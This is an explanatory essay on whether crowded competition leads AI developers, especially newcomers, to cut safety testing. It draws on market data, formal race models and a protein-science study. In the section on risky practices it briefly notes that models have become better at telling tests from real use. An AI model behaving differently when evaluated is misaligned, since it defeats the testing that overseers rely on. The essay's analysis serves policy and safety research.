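# Does competition push new AI developers toward riskier practices?

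## What counts as crowding and risky entry, and how crowded the field is

Companies in the United States, China and a few other countries compete to build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many kinds of task. Before selling a new model, a company usually tests it for dangerous abilities and builds in protections against misuse. A scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations found that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Competition could plausibly affect how much of this a company does, and many people suspect that it affects newcomers most.

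Suppose a two-year-old company has finished a model that scores slightly higher in the company's own tests than anything on sale. Its safety staff have found that the model will sometimes help a user break into a computer network, and they want eight more weeks to learn how often this happens and to build a filter. Two rivals will probably release new models in that time. If the company waits, it may never hold the lead, and its investors will notice. If it launches now, some of the harm from a bad filter will fall on people who have never heard of the company. Would an older, richer company with the same model and test results choose differently?

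### Entrants, incumbents and laggards

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. An entrant is a developer that has just reached the frontier, and a late entrant is one that gets there after many others. An incumbent is a developer that was already established at the frontier when an entrant arrived. A laggard is any developer whose best model is less capable than the leader's.

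Entrants usually start as laggards, but the two categories differ in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's first scored model, in July 2023, was about 7 points below OpenAI's GPT-4. In February 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead, so an entrant was ahead of every incumbent. Meta, an incumbent that had been releasing models since before GPT-4, was a laggard in April 2025, when its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 and the best model about 145.

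Meta in 2025 is a useful case for testing whether being behind makes firms careless, and Anthropic in 2024 is a useful case for testing whether being new does.

### Three kinds of crowding and three claims about it

A field becomes more crowded when it gains rivals, when their capabilities get closer, or when they put more pressure on each other's profits. Any of these can happen without the others. The company with the eight-week decision could lose its whole advantage to one rival two weeks behind, but twenty rivals a year behind would not threaten it in that time. The effect of pressure on profits is less clear. If customers treat the best few models as interchangeable and buy on price, launching first earns less, which weakens the reason to rush but also leaves less money for testing.

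"Competition makes new developers reckless" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The general effect is the claim that crowding makes all firms in a market less careful. If it is real, following the same firms over time should show that incumbents, too, test less once rivals close in. The entrant effect is the claim that crowding makes entrants less careful than incumbents. If so, the gap in care between the two groups should widen as the field gets more crowded and narrow as it gets less crowded. The selection effect is the claim that the firms that enter were already willing to take more risk, so entry and risk go together without one causing the other. The gap should then exist from an entrant's first day, stay about the same size however crowded the field is, and match how the founders behaved before they had these rivals.

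Suppose the two-year-old company launches without the extra eight weeks of testing. If the incumbents have also cut their testing recently, that is evidence for the general effect. If they haven't, while newcomers have cut more with each new rival, the entrant effect looks more likely. If the founders ran their last business the same way with no competitors, selection may be the full explanation. More than one of these can be true. Seeing careless newcomers beside careful incumbents at a single point in time can't separate the entrant effect from the selection effect, since both predict it. The difference matters for policy because screening newcomers could counter selection but would do little about incumbents who cut corners in response to a close rival.

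### Risky practices and bold bets

A deployment practice is risky here if it raises the chance or the size of harm to people outside the firm. The clearest example is shortened testing. Another is releasing a model with weak safeguards, meaning filters, monitoring or access limits that a determined user can get around. Sometimes only these safeguards keep the public from using a model's dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

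A third practice is to publish the system card late or not at all. A system card is the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It often accompanies a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Finally, a release can be irreversible. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it if a flaw turns up later. The risk depends on what the model can do, so an open release of a weak model may be safe.

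Outsiders can observe only some of these practices. Anyone can check whether a system card exists, but hardly anyone outside the firm can check how hard the testers tried. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that the most capable models are now also the least transparent. A firm may therefore test thoroughly without publishing a card, or publish a long card after rushed testing. The number of weeks spent testing is also an inconsistent measure of care. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the same eight weeks may provide less assurance than they did two years ago.

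None of this covers a company that stakes its funds on an untried model design or sells below cost to win customers. If those bets fail, the investors lose their money. Entrants make many such bets, which are not evidence of carelessness towards the public.

### Counting the rivals

The number of new models each year rose steeply and then levelled off. Akimitsu's study of concentration along the AI supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) counts 30 frontier models in 2022, 121 in 2023, 168 in 2024 and 164 in 2025. Its count of 23 for 2026, through July, is too incomplete to show a slowdown, since Epoch's capability table lists more than 50 releases, including small variants, over the same months. Stanford HAI counts 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, using a narrower list that Epoch's staff pick by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation.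 Both counts draw on Epoch's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a levelling-off than agreement between independent counts would be.

The two counts differ on which country leads. On Akimitsu's broader count, Chinese organisations released 79 models in 2025 and American ones 68. On the narrower list, the United States leads China by 50 to 30, with South Korea third at 5. There are fewer firms than models, since OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42 of the 95 notable models. In September 2026 alone, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models and five American ones launched or updated at least ten, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei that NDTV reported.

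Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopolist scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu puts the index for model usage at 1,149 on 20 July 2026, equivalent to about nine firms of equal size, with no provider holding a fifth of the market. Measured by who produces the models, the index was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size. The usage figure may not represent the whole market because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models in one place. Its users are probably more willing than most to switch models. Chinese models drew about 66 percent of the activity there, and their share of the whole market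 is unlikely to be that high.

The field is fragmented by firm but highly concentrated by country. When the same developers are grouped by country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares.

### How close they are

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks, and Epoch AI found that none kept it for a hundred days. The company in the example is being asked to wait slightly longer than a typical lead lasts.

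But the median overstates the turnover among firms. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering), the top score passed to a new model twelve times between September 2024 and June 2026. In seven of those cases, OpenAI replaced its own model. Every record-holder came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some changes are also too small to mean much. One edition of the index puts GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a later edition reverses their order.

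Many more developers are now close to the leader than at the end of 2023. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By 2 August 2026, ten developers, including the leader, had released a model within 14 points of the top score, or about a year's progress. At the end of 2023, when the best score was rising by about 6 points a year, only Anthropic was within a year of OpenAI, and barely. These are rough estimates from noisy scores, but the change is large.

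Estimates of how far followers trail the leading developers vary by source. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap of 8 points on Epoch's scale. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so points convert to time only loosely. Epoch AI puts the average lag for Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) suggests a smaller gap. It reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7 percent in March 2026. On Epoch's scale, R1 never caught up and was about 3 points short of OpenAI's o1.

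By November 2026 it was no longer clear which developer led. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' benchmark of specialist work, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). In the last full week of the month, Gemini 4 Carbon led on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

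In the Arena scores reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), only 26 points separate first place from tenth. By the standard formula for such ratings, users would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54 times in 100. The best Chinese model, in 22nd place, would beat the leader about 44 times in 100. These votes measure users' preferences rather than the models' abilities, but those preferences are what firms are trying to satisfy.

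### Pressure on profits and the cost of entry

There is little direct evidence on profits, so prices are the best available substitute. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for the weaker model it replaced. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in the same fortnight, costs $4.50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Costs may be falling too, so lower prices do not prove thinner margins. DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, suggesting that the field now resembles a commodity market if the top model's lead really has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent. But Epoch's scale has no natural zero, so percentages on it mean little, and it is clearer that the lead has shrunk than by how much.

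Entry remains expensive. Universities now produce almost no notable models. In 2025, industry produced 87 and academia one. Akimitsu estimates that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips on which developers train models, so entrants depend largely on the same supplier. But following takes fewer resources than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took little more than a hundredth of the computation, though its estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

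The table lists the main entrants since 2021, based on Epoch AI's scores. Each date is for the first general-purpose model that Epoch scored under the developer's name. A developer may have released its first model earlier, as the version numbers in Claude 2 and Grok-2 suggest. Alibaba counts as an entrant because it is new to this field, although the company is old.

| Developer | Country | First scored model | Points behind the best model then | Points behind, 2 August 2026 |
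|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude 2, July 2023 | 7 | 0 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen-14B, September 2023 | 14 | 6 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 14 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 | 8 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | Grok-2, December 2024 | 6 | 9 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 | 5 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-4.6, September 2025 | 9 | 10 |
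| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M2.5, February 2026 | 9 | 15 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small, July 2026 | 12 | 12 |

Only Anthropic has gone from entrant to leader on this index, and most other entrants are no closer to the top than when they arrived. A developer's distance from the leader can also change within days. Grok-2 was 6 points behind on 12 December 2024 and 12 points behind five days later, when OpenAI released o1.

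The table leaves out developers that dropped out, including Stability AI, Baichuan and 01.AI, which all had scored models in 2023 but none after March 2024. If careless entrants fail sooner than careful ones, or the reverse, comparing only the survivors' safety records will give a false picture of entrants as a whole.

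## How adding competitors changes the choice between speed and safety

Researchers can't tell from the records of surviving firms how careful those firms would have been with fewer rivals. In a formal model, they can change the number of firms and hold everything else fixed. The results apply only to the model's simplified firms, but they show which assumptions underlie the common worry that adding competitors makes firms less careful.

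### A race in which precautions cost points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers build nothing, so their precautions have no effect.

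A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The examples below use e = 0.5, so a rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own.

The number µ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 1, no team is more than a point ahead of another in capability, so any team can make up its deficit by taking risks. If µ is 4, two teams are over a point apart more than half the time, and the weaker one cannot overtake a fully careful rival even by dropping every precaution.

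The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team gains e from being the one that built it. The cost of the cut is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

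s = µ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if µ is at least en. A new rival leaves the gain from a cut unchanged and shrinks the cost. A team that will probably lose has little success of its own to put at risk.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, and nobody else's. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety also lets it pass rivals slightly more capable than itself. Setting the gain from passing them equal to the added risk gives

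e(n − 1)s / (1 − s′) = x,

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line solves this equation:

s = x/K, with K = 1 + e(n − 1),

up to the maximum of 1. Averaging 1 − s over the possible capabilities of the winner gives the chance of disaster. It is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is K or more.

When e is 0.5, K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. If µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from about 56 percent (1 − 2/4.5) to about 72 percent (1 − 5/18). If µ is 4, the same change lowers it from about 4.7 percent (2.25/48) to about 4.0 percent (243/6,144).

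### Why more teams can lower the risk

Because K grows with n, a team of any given capability takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals, unless it is strong enough to take full precautions either way. This is true even where the public becomes safer, so the reversal does not come from teams becoming more careful.

Adding teams changes who wins. The least capable teams choose the least safety, and a team with no capability takes no precautions at all, but a weak team can win only if every other team is weaker still. As more teams join, they are less likely to all be weak, which is how Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal. At µ = 4, the chance that the best team's capability is below 1.5 falls from 14 percent with two teams to less than 1 percent with five.

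Their explanation leaves out part of the calculation. Five teams take full precautions only when capability is above 3, so the winner is more likely to have cut some precautions with five teams (24 percent of the time) than with two (14 percent). But those cuts average a sixth of full safety with five teams and a third with two, so across all races the winner gives up less safety with five teams.

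The benefit is small. At this level of enmity, it begins when µ reaches about 3.8, where the risk is already near 5 percent, and going from two teams to five never lowers the risk by more than 2 percentage points. At lower values of µ, the same change can raise the risk by as much as 27 percentage points. The benefit also depends on losing teams doing no harm. If the weakest of five teams can release its AI after losing, its lack of precautions matters, and adding teams leads to more careless releases.

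The same formula applies to the entrant effect, to the extent that entrants are the weaker teams. At µ = 4, a team with capability 3 takes full precautions whether it faces one rival or four. A team with capability 1 cuts its safety from 0.67 to 0.33 when the field grows from two teams to five, so the safety gap between them doubles. At µ = 1, teams with capabilities 1 and 0.5 both halve their precautions, so the gap between them halves too. Adding competitors therefore widens the gap only while the stronger team has no reason to cut its precautions.

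### What rivals know about each other

If every team knows every capability, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. The second team can match the leader's score only by choosing a safety level lower by Δ. If it does so and wins, its AI works with probability s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where 1 − e is the value it places on the leader's success. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. At e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can take full precautions, but one ahead by 0.1 can choose a safety level of only 0.2.

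With more teams, the second-place team is more likely to be close behind the leader. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so at µ = 4 it falls from 1.33 points with two teams to 0.67 with five. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 0.5 throughout.

| Capabilities that teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
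|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

In every case shown, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the race. When capability matters a lot, knowing everyone's is much more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. A leader that also knows its rivals' capabilities takes risks whenever one of them is close, which happens far more often.

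In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was closest to the first row, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Public rankings have since moved developers some way towards the last row, although each developer still keeps its unreleased models private. Extra teams lower the risk only in the middle row, so this shift makes that result less reassuring.

Teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival for holding back. Secrecy looks worse when firms interact repeatedly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy can remove one reason to hurry, which is knowing that a rival is close, but it also prevents a firm from checking whether its rival is keeping to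 the agreed pace.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Precautions lower a team's score in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but they cost no money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that must spend scarce resources on both speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

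When more firms divide the same total resources, they devote a larger share of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A single firm with all the resources has no rivals, so it gains only an earlier arrival from speed. When there are several firms, each can also use speed to take the prize from the others, though the firms together gain nothing from a change of winner.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative when the number of firms passes a critical level, and that firms still race above that level. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the model (2026), a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it. Two of the three researchers teach at the school.

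Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the winner, that a catastrophe means a loss of 30 for every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, so the prize is not worth the risk. But a firm that stays out while three others race can expect −9. If it joins them and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it can expect about −7.3. Even if its entry raises the chance of catastrophe to 32 percent, it can expect −7.9, which is still better than staying out, though all four firms would be better off if nobody raced.

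*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms value the option to wait before they invest. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. The threat of a worse shared disaster makes a firm hold back only to the extent that its own restraint makes the disaster less likely, so severity alone is not enough.

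More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it less dangerous when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. With few firms, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, better-funded developers may spend some of the extra money on safety. An investor who backs a new developer adds both a competitor and money, and the result about splitting a fixed pool of resources covers only the effect of adding a competitor.

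### The price of a month's delay

Gan, an economist, instead assumes that each new developer, or lab, brings its own computing power. Gan's model covers a future period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. It spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future earnings. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time, so people understand the most dangerous AI better by the time it arrives.

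Competing labs have two reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together. First, each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. If one of three labs slows down, the lower risk protects all three businesses, but that lab counts only the protection of its own. Second, the labs are competing for commercial leadership, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. If the company in the earlier example had two equally advanced rivals, waiting eight weeks for more tests would lower its chance of winning from 33 percent to about 30 percent.

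Gan combines the two forces into a hurdle, the reduction in danger that a lab would require before accepting one more month of delay. The danger here is the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period. A hurdle of 1 percent means that the month must cut this total by 0.01. For N labs the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term covers impatience and the danger a lab ignores, with r a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. The second covers the contest, where κ is the advantage from each month of head start, set at 0.075, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. With three labs, π is one half, so the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that sets one pace for all labs, no lab can get ahead and the labs together count all the danger, so the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25 percent a month.

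| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pace for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each added lab raises the hurdle because every lab then has one more rival it can take the prize from and one more business whose protection it ignores. With four labs, each already puts everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into capability, so adding a fifth changes nothing.

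These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, and that each lab contributes an equal share. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the competitive pressure is strongest with three labs and weaker with four, so each lab may slow down a little when a fourth enters. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because there are more places where something can go wrong. Someone who looked only at how each lab behaved could wrongly conclude that the added labs had done no harm.

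One lab's restraint achieves little here. If one of three labs cuts its capability work to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The Harris School of Public Policy describes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model more hopefully, saying that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

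Gan's algebra suggests that when one lab shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a losing lab keeps, and speed up if the prize is small. The prize needed to make rivals slow down grows quickly with the number of labs. With two labs any prize is enough, with three it must be worth more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and with four more than eight times. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread in a small field, whatever pledges real companies make.

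### How much of this anyone has measured

Very little of Gan's example is based on measurement. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the value of the prize, the discount rate and the rate at which computing power grows. Gan also set the important number κ by working backwards from the assumption that three labs would spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability. The example therefore shows how strong the contest must be if real labs race this fast, but it cannot show that they would.

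The results depend most on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it is below about 12 percent, impatience and the ignored hazard are enough to push labs past the assumed pace even without competition. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that a full-speed race should be more dangerous than general estimates imply.

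The model also can't show whether labs would cut their safety work, because Gan fixed the amount. Gan had to do this because customers' payments don't count toward a lab's reward, so a lab free to choose would move the computing power that serves customers into safety. When Gan instead requires every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, three racing labs raise their capability work to 75 percent, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent, but the extra speed offsets part of the added protection.

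### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow, at least by their own standards. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each have a finished AI product that may be unsafe. A firm can release now, which reveals for certain whether its product is safe, or test privately and decide later. Tests catch only some unsafe products. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its product proves safe and its rival releases later.

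When tests are perfect, a firm learns nothing from releasing early that it wouldn't learn from a test. The two firms together therefore do best by waiting whenever an untested release would lose money on average. For example, if each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and a firm's liability for an unsafe product equals one period's profit from a safe one, an untested release loses 10 percent of that profit on average. The example also assumes that the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market and that the firms care equally about both periods.

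If the two products have unrelated flaws, both are safe about 20 percent of the time. A firm has to share the market later, and benefits from going first, only in that case. The advantage is worth about 0.06, less than the 0.10 a firm loses by releasing early alone, so a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. But if the rival releases, the two share the early market and the early losses. Each then loses only 0.05, so both release. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off waiting, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

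If the products share all their flaws, both are safe 45 percent of the time and the advantage rises to about 0.14. Each firm then releases early, regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Similar technology makes a premature release more likely because a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a rival that also has one. Many AI products are built on a few underlying models, so this case may be common.

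Shared flaws have the opposite effect when tests are poor. A rival's release is then the best available test of a firm's own product, and the rival bears any loss. Suppose the chance of an unsafe product is 60 percent, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release early, each can expect a profit of 0.10. If only one does, it can expect 0.04, while the firm that waits can expect 0.16. If both wait, each can expect about 0.07. Each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so both wait and miss the higher profit they could expect from releasing early together.

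Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", using "entry" to mean an existing firm's early release of a product. Early release is too rare to maximize the two firms' combined profit, but the public may prefer the delay. When the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that waiting is usually best for the firms and the public combined. The mechanism also requires that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. Rivals would learn just as much from an open-weight model, but nobody could recall it.

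The model always has two firms, so it compares competition with coordination but cannot show the effect of adding a third or a tenth firm. A larger field might give each firm more rivals to learn from and to fear.

### Races to publish the shapes of proteins

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used real data from structural biology to test whether scientists who compete to publish first do worse work. Scientists in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein used the archive's objective measures of each structure's quality.

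In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature. More time improves the result but raises the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most scientists, so they should also be the most rushed. Consistent with this, Hill and Stein found that structures with higher potential, judged by what could be known in advance, drew more competition, were completed faster and were of lower quality. They estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

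Important proteins may also be more difficult to work on, which could explain the pattern without competition. Hill and Stein tested this with scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these scientists' promising structures should be just as rushed and poor as other scientists'. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that competition accounts for a good part of it.

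The reward for winning these scientific races is also smaller than in most models of AI races. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that winners get more attention, but that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Scientists rush even though second place is worth a good deal, so competition can encourage rushing even when the loser still gets something.

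The study has two weaknesses as a guide to AI developers. First, promising proteins attract more rivals but also offer a bigger reward, and scientists might hurry for the reward alone. Second, a poor structure mostly wastes other scientists' time and money, since somebody can redo the work. The scientist who published it also bears some of the embarrassment. An AI developer that rushes may cause harm that nobody can undo, and because that harm would fall mostly on strangers, the developer has less reason to avoid it.

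### Which assumptions decide the direction

The effect of adding competitors depends first on whether losing developers can do harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' modelled race, extra teams improved safety only when the winner's precautions were the only ones that mattered. Several developers now sell powerful models at the same time, and a failure at the eighth-best developer can hurt people whatever the best one does. This favours the view that each new developer adds risk, though a weaker model may do less damage.

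The effect of adding a competitor also depends on whether it changes the value of being first. Gan assumes that each month of head start gives the same advantage however many labs compete. But a new rival may shrink that advantage if customers find its model interchangeable with the others. By Gan's figures, if a third lab's arrival halved the value of a head start, the chance of catastrophe would fall slightly, from 53 percent with two labs to 49 percent with three.

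The models also assume that safety always slows a firm down or uses resources it could put toward speed. If customers or regulators punished unsafe products heavily enough, precautions would help a firm win, and adding competitors could make firms more careful.

Finally, little in these models is specific to newcomers. Gan's labs start out identical, as do Choi and colleagues' firms. Armstrong and colleagues' teams differ only in capability, which depends on luck. None of the models includes an incumbent with a profitable business to protect or an entrant whose investors will leave if it comes second. The models give reasons to expect that adding competitors affects developers in general in many conditions, and one gives a reason to expect a firm that is behind to take less care.

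## Why a firm that is behind takes larger gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions because they have no other way to raise their scores. Economists who study contests explain more generally why firms that are behind gamble. When only first place wins a prize, a firm that expects to lose has a better chance of winning with an uncertain result than with a predictable one, even if the uncertain result is worse on average.

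### Why a wider spread helps the laggard

Suppose that the leader's next model will score exactly 100 and that only the best model earns anything. If a laggard follows a conventional plan, its possible scores form a bell curve with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 3, so its model has about a two-thirds chance of scoring within 3 points of 90. The laggard would then beat the leader about once in 2,300 attempts.

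The laggard could instead bet on an untried design whose score averages 88 with a standard deviation of 15. This plan is worse on average, but it wins about 21 percent of the time. A very low score leaves the laggard no worse off than a narrow loss, because a score of 60 earns the same as a score of 95.

The leader has the opposite incentive. If it switched to a plan averaging 98 with a standard deviation of 15 while the laggard kept its conventional plan, the leader would lose about 30 percent of the time instead of almost never.

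A firm that is behind has less reason to gamble when second place also has value. Suppose a third firm will score exactly 80, and the laggard gets nothing if it finishes below that. The conventional plan almost guarantees second place, while the gamble wins 21 percent of the time but comes last about 30 percent of the time. The gamble is better only if second place is worth less than about 42 percent of first. If second place is worth half as much as first, the conventional plan is worth 0.50 of the top prize on average and the gamble about 0.46.

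Having more rivals can make gambling attractive even to firms that are not behind. Suppose every firm's conventional plan averages 90 with a standard deviation of 3, and only first place counts. Against one rival using the conventional plan, a firm wins 50 percent of the time with the same plan and 45 percent with the gamble, so it does not gamble. Against four rivals using the conventional plan, it wins 20 percent of the time with that plan and 37 percent with the gamble. If all five firms gamble, each again wins 20 percent of the time, but with a design that is worse on average. A firm that then returned to the conventional plan alone would win only about 10 percent of the time.

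How far this applies to AI developers depends on how much the runners-up earn. No provider had as much as a fifth of the usage that Akimitsu measured in July 2026, so customers were paying many developers. Investors may still reward first place far more than customers do.

### Leaders copy and laggards differ

Real races have many rounds, and a firm that loses one round can still win a later one. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, find that patient players do the same when one is far enough ahead of the other. They also give a condition under which both players, including the leader, take risks while the race is close, which soon makes one of them dominant.

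A firm that is behind can also gamble by choosing a different line of research from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed budgets that improve their products step by step, each choosing between two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same, while firms on different paths have independent results. Cabral's example is two laboratories choosing which ceramic to test as a superconductor, where success depends on the material and not on who tests it.

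A leader that is far enough ahead would lose more from being caught than it would gain from another step, so it wants to copy the laggard, while the laggard wants to differ. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often and the laggard less often. Suppose the better path works 60 percent of the time and the other works 50 percent of the time. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the other, the gap shrinks 20 percent of the time and grows 30 percent of the time. The laggard accepts those odds because it could never catch up on the leader's path.

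The leader therefore tends to pull further ahead. This result holds only when the paths are nearly equal, because if one path is much better, both firms choose it. It also depends on there being only two firms. Cabral compares the race to sailing, where a leader can match the course of a single rival but needs a more complicated strategy against a fleet.

These are models of technical risk, and neither firm in them can endanger anyone else. To learn whether people who are behind take less care, researchers need a race in which players can choose to be careless.

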